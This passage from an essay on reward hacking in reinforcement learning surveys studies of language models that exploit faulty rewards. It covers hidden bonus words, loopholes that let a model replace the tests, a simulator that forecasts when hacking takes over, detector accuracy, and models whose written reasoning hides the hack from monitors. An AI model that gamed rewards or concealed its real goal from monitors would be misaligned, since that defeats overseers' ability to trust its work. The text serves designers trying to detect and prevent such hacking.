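Even a profitable shortcut does no harm if the model never tries it. A designer can sample answers from the untrained model and count how often the shortcut turns up. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports experiments on what training does with behavior of different initial frequencies. The company, which runs reinforcement learning for other developers, had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write stories about an ancient forest. In each run, the reward included a bonus for one particular word that the prompt never mentioned:

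| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half of the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Six words are not enough evidence for Prime Intellect's conclusion that no behavior is too rare for training to amplify. At 128 stories per step, 100 steps produce 12,800 stories, so "Tuesday" would appear about 20 times even if training never made it more common. A behavior with a probability of one in a million would most likely not appear at all in that many stories.

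But designers can't easily confirm that a behavior is that rare. The percentages in the table all match counts out of 640 stories, which would mean that "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. If a designer checks 640 answers and finds no example of a shortcut, the shortcut's true rate could still be as high as about 0.5% (roughly 3 divided by the number of answers, at 95% confidence). "Ocean" started at about that rate and was in half of the stories by step 44. To rule out rates above 0.01%, a designer would have to check about 30,000 answers and find no examples.

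In a second set of experiments, the model wrote short texts under rules such as "exactly five sentences" and "no commas". The hidden bonus was for the word "silver". Prime Intellect varied only how the rules counted towards the reward:

| Credit for the rules | Score on the rules during training | Steps until half of the texts had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the text follows every rule | near 0 throughout | 38 |
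| For the easiest rule alone | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| If the text follows any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Share of all rules followed | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Share of seven rules followed | 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The bonus word took over fastest under the all-or-nothing reward and slowest under the two partial-credit rewards. When all the texts in a group score 0 on the rules, or all score 1, only the bonus word separates their rewards. Partial credit can also separate them by how well they follow the rules, but here that only delayed the takeover.

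Adding a rule against the letter *v* made the model start using the word "silver" sooner, even though the word breaks that rule. The rule was so hard to follow that the model's score on the rules stopped improving, but the model could still earn the bonus for using "silver".

Instructions also backfired. Use of the word rose sharply at step 64 with no extra instruction, but at step 41 when the prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colors. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the steps were 66 and 53. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals made related words more likely, even though the instruction was to avoid them. Prime Intellect gives only one result for each condition, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

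None of these runs involved program tests, so they are more relevant to text scores than most evidence on reward hacking. But the bonus was artificial, because "silver" never helped with the task, whereas an extra topic label is sometimes correct. The featured run cost $0.64 and took 30 minutes, so a designer could afford to test a real reward on a small model first.

### Forecasting when hacking takes over

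How soon hacking takes over during training depends on more than how often the model hacks beforehand. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained Qwen models on programming problems with loopholes, such as one that lets the model replace the tests. They recorded the onset of hacking, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. A model that hacked more often before training could reach onset later than one that hacked less. Onset also changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem, and it varied between repeated runs of the same set-up.

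Their simulator forecasts the onset without running the training. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that an answer is correct, a hack or something else. Every simulated step then works as follows:

1. It draws rollouts for the current problems from these probabilities.
2. It compares their rewards within each group, as GRPO does.
3. It adjusts the probabilities for all problems, because rewarding a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others.

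Deng and colleagues estimated the size of these adjustments from ten real runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then simulated eight set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model and compared the forecasts with real runs. The forecasts of the median onset of hacking were off by 11.3% on average. Predictions made from five real runs about five others were off by 23.5%, since the median of a handful of runs is noisy. Both methods had zero error on one set-up, probably because hacking never took over there and the onset defaulted to the last step. Without that set-up, the average errors are about 13% and 27%.

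The forecasts also ranked the set-ups by risk roughly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Deng and colleagues used them to choose four ways of ordering the problems, which in real training delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orderings. Starting with the easiest problems, a common practice, was among the worse choices, possibly because it leaves the hard problems for the end, when few correct answers can compete with the hacks. Sampling more rollouts per problem also tended to make hacking start earlier, because it gives the model more chances to find the loophole.

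The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger model takes about 49. The simulator therefore saves GPU time when a designer compares three or more set-ups. This estimate excludes the time needed to generate the 1,024 answers per problem that the simulator uses to estimate the starting probabilities.

All of this evidence comes from program tests, where an answer either exploits the loophole or doesn't. Over-listing is a matter of degree, so a designer would first have to choose a cutoff, such as twice as many labels as the reference. The forecasts may also be less accurate for behavior that grows one label at a time.

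### Measures that earn no reward

Once training starts, the designer needs at least one score that is not part of the reward. Exact match and macro F1 are obvious choices for a model trained on F1. The designer can also track the average number of labels per answer to detect over-listing, and the share of answers that consist of the most common label to detect a drift towards it.

The measure should not share the reward's weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues drew their panel of judges from three model families because a single judge might accept the same bad answers as the training grader.

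A larger model may still exploit an environment that passed these checks with a small one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* studied four environments with faulty rewards and found that more capable agents typically earned higher training rewards but lower true rewards. In some cases, the true reward dropped sharply once agents passed a capability threshold.

The check also needs enough examples. In Verma's run with the search agent, exact match fell by about 7 points while F1 stayed level. With 200 test questions, a drop of that size is only 1.6 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions it is 3.7 times the standard error. (Using the same questions each time usually makes the comparison sharper.)

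When the reward and the stricter measure diverge, someone has to read the answers. The most informative ones have a high reward and a low score on the stricter measure, and it helps to compare them with earlier answers to the same inputs. Side effects can also reveal a hack. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points because the model had switched to a different kind of story. Tracking common words could reveal such a change even if nobody knew about the bonus.

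Prime Intellect also tracked how much the hidden bonus varied within a group of answers, and found that the variation peaked within two steps of the takeover. This peak doesn't give early warning, because the variance of a yes-or-no reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is always highest when half of the answers already earn it.

### Detectors that read the answers

Nobody can read thousands of rollouts per step, so designers use a second model to flag suspicious ones. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets of hacked and honest answers and tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. The best model had an AUROC of 0.962 and the worst 0.817. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing would give 0.5.

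The four strongest detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long tool-use sessions than on the other data. These sessions differ from the rest in several ways, so length may not be the cause.

One category, output style gaming, is closely related to the flaws of text scores. It covers answers that exploit features such as keyword counts and length. One example is a recommendation letter stuffed with superlatives because the score counts positive words. The same four detectors classified 91% to 95% of the examples in this category correctly. However, the prompt for the recommendation letter mentions the scoring rule, which gives the detector a strong hint. Topic-labeling prompts seldom include such a hint, and a list with two doubtful topics looks much like an honest attempt.

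When hacking is rare, even a good detector can raise more false alarms than it finds hacks. The detector with the lowest false-alarm rate in the test, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest answers. If 1% of rollouts are hacks, it would raise at least two false alarms for every hack it finds.

Training a detector on known hacks does not reliably help it detect new ones. Quan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter detector on five of the six sources and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each source. Average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but AUROC on *School of Reward Hacks*, the source with many short writing tasks, fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

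### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models reason in writing before they answer, and a detector can read this reasoning too. This works well if the model writes down what it is doing, but Yan and Hewitt (2026) found in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that models trained on faulty rewards mostly don't.

One study used three tasks. In the first, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In the second, the model had to compare two equally good responses, and the reward favored whichever came from Gemini. The third rewarded programs that passed some tests but not all. Three models learned these hacks and used them in 87% of test answers on average. A monitor that saw only the prompt and the reasoning flagged 18% of the hacked answers.

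The models' reasoning usually stayed on the stated task. A model would write about keeping within the word limit and then produce an answer up to three times too long. Nobody had penalized the models for revealing anything in their reasoning. Because the reward favored a different goal from the one in the prompt, a model could learn to pursue the rewarded goal while still reasoning about the stated one.

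Unlike F1, these rewards directly contradicted the prompt. But the monitor did about as badly on average when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so its failure did not depend on the contradiction. It did better with the one model that listed the many topics it planned to cover, since a long list suggests a long answer. A model that weighs doubtful labels one by one might be similarly easy to catch.

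Yan and Hewitt's partial remedy starts by showing a language model several answers to the same prompt, with their rewards, and asking it to describe what the reward favors. In one case, the model correctly identified that the reward favored responses by Gemini regardless of quality. They then trained a fresh copy of the model with this description in half of the prompts, and taught it to produce the resulting reasoning without the description. After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of hacked answers. The models still hacked 79% of the time, so the method is more useful for detecting hacking than for preventing it. It also caused more false alarms about models trained on the correct reward, mainly in the comparison task.

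The first step is useful on its own. A designer could give a language model some topic lists with their F1 scores and ask what seems to raise the scores.

### Penalties, screening and altered prompts

A designer who has a detector for reward hacking can subtract a penalty from the reward of flagged answers or leave those answers out of the update, which is called screening. Wong and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3-4B. In their coding environment, the model can earn full marks by supplying its own version of the function that runs the tests.

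In preliminary runs in 2025, with three seeds per setting, the team first used perfect labels instead of a detector. Without intervention, the trained model hacked on about 79% of test problems. Penalties reduced this to roughly 0% and screening to 0.9%, and in both cases the model solved at least as many problems as one trained without the loophole. When the team made 10% of the labels wrong at random, the hacking rate with penalties averaged 15%.

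Real detectors did worse in the later study, which used ten seeds and trained for longer. Most runs still ended in hacking with a standard judge or probe (a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations). Judges that had scored about equally well before training also gave different results when used as penalties. The final model solved 12.7% of the problems with the weaker of two judges, barely more than before training, and 19.4% with the stronger one. Ward, Hu and colleagues found in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) that penalizing only the cases a detector catches can leave a model that hacks in ways the detector misses.

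An imperfect detector deters hacking less when problems are difficult. Suppose a program earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and loses 3 if it is flagged as a hack. If the detector correctly classifies 90% of hacks and 90% of honest answers, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability *s* earns 0.5 + 3*s* − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2 + 3*s*. The honest attempt earns more only if *s* is above 20%, which was the model's average success rate on the standard training problems. A penalty of 3.75 or more would remove this threshold, but it would also take more reward from honest answers that are wrongly flagged.

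Easier problems reduced hacking. Without a detector, all ten runs ended in hacking when the initial success rate was 20%, compared with six of ten when it was 49%. With the easier problems, hacking also started about 70 steps later on average, and the final models solved 4 percentage points more of the test problems. This is consistent with the finding that starting with easy problems speeds up hacking, because that ordering only postpones the hard ones. Wong and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for the share of tests passed, but saw no clear effect.

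Designers can instead change the prompt, which requires no detector. In inoculation prompting, the designer tells the model in the training prompt that exploiting the loophole is fine, then removes that sentence after training, hoping the model will hack only when told it may. In the preliminary Qwen3-4B runs, this helped only partly, and the results varied widely between runs. The prompt that worked best, which described the loophole, also reduced coding performance the most. The method worked better in Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzle, where two models hacked nearly 100% of the time during training with a prompt that explained the loophole, and almost never after that prompt was removed.

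These coding and puzzle results all come from program tests, where the hack is a distinct act that designers can name in a prompt and recognize with a detector. Two other environments in the benchmark have rewards closer to overlap scores. The medical chat gives half marks for agreeing with the patient. The other environment has the model write short biographies and rewards the number of facts, the share of them that are true, and the quality of the writing. The model learned to add more facts at the expense of accuracy.

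Wong and colleagues first used standard detectors, then an improved version that flagged more answers and trained on easier examples. The improved version also used a stronger judge, or screening in place of penalties for the probe. These are the changes in the hacking rate compared with no detector:

| Environment and detector | Standard version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | no reduction | −22.4 points |
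| Medical chat, judge | some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | no reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | no reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical chat, both improved detectors reduced agreement with wrong suggestions to the level of a model trained without the patients' suggestions. The probe lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while the judge did not lower it. The biography probe performed poorly because its training data came from elsewhere. It detected 68% of the hacks in that data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

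The biography scorer already checks each fact against a reference text, so it could lower the reward for every false one, much as the Tversky weight *a* penalizes wrong labels. A designer may therefore not need a detector for the biographies.
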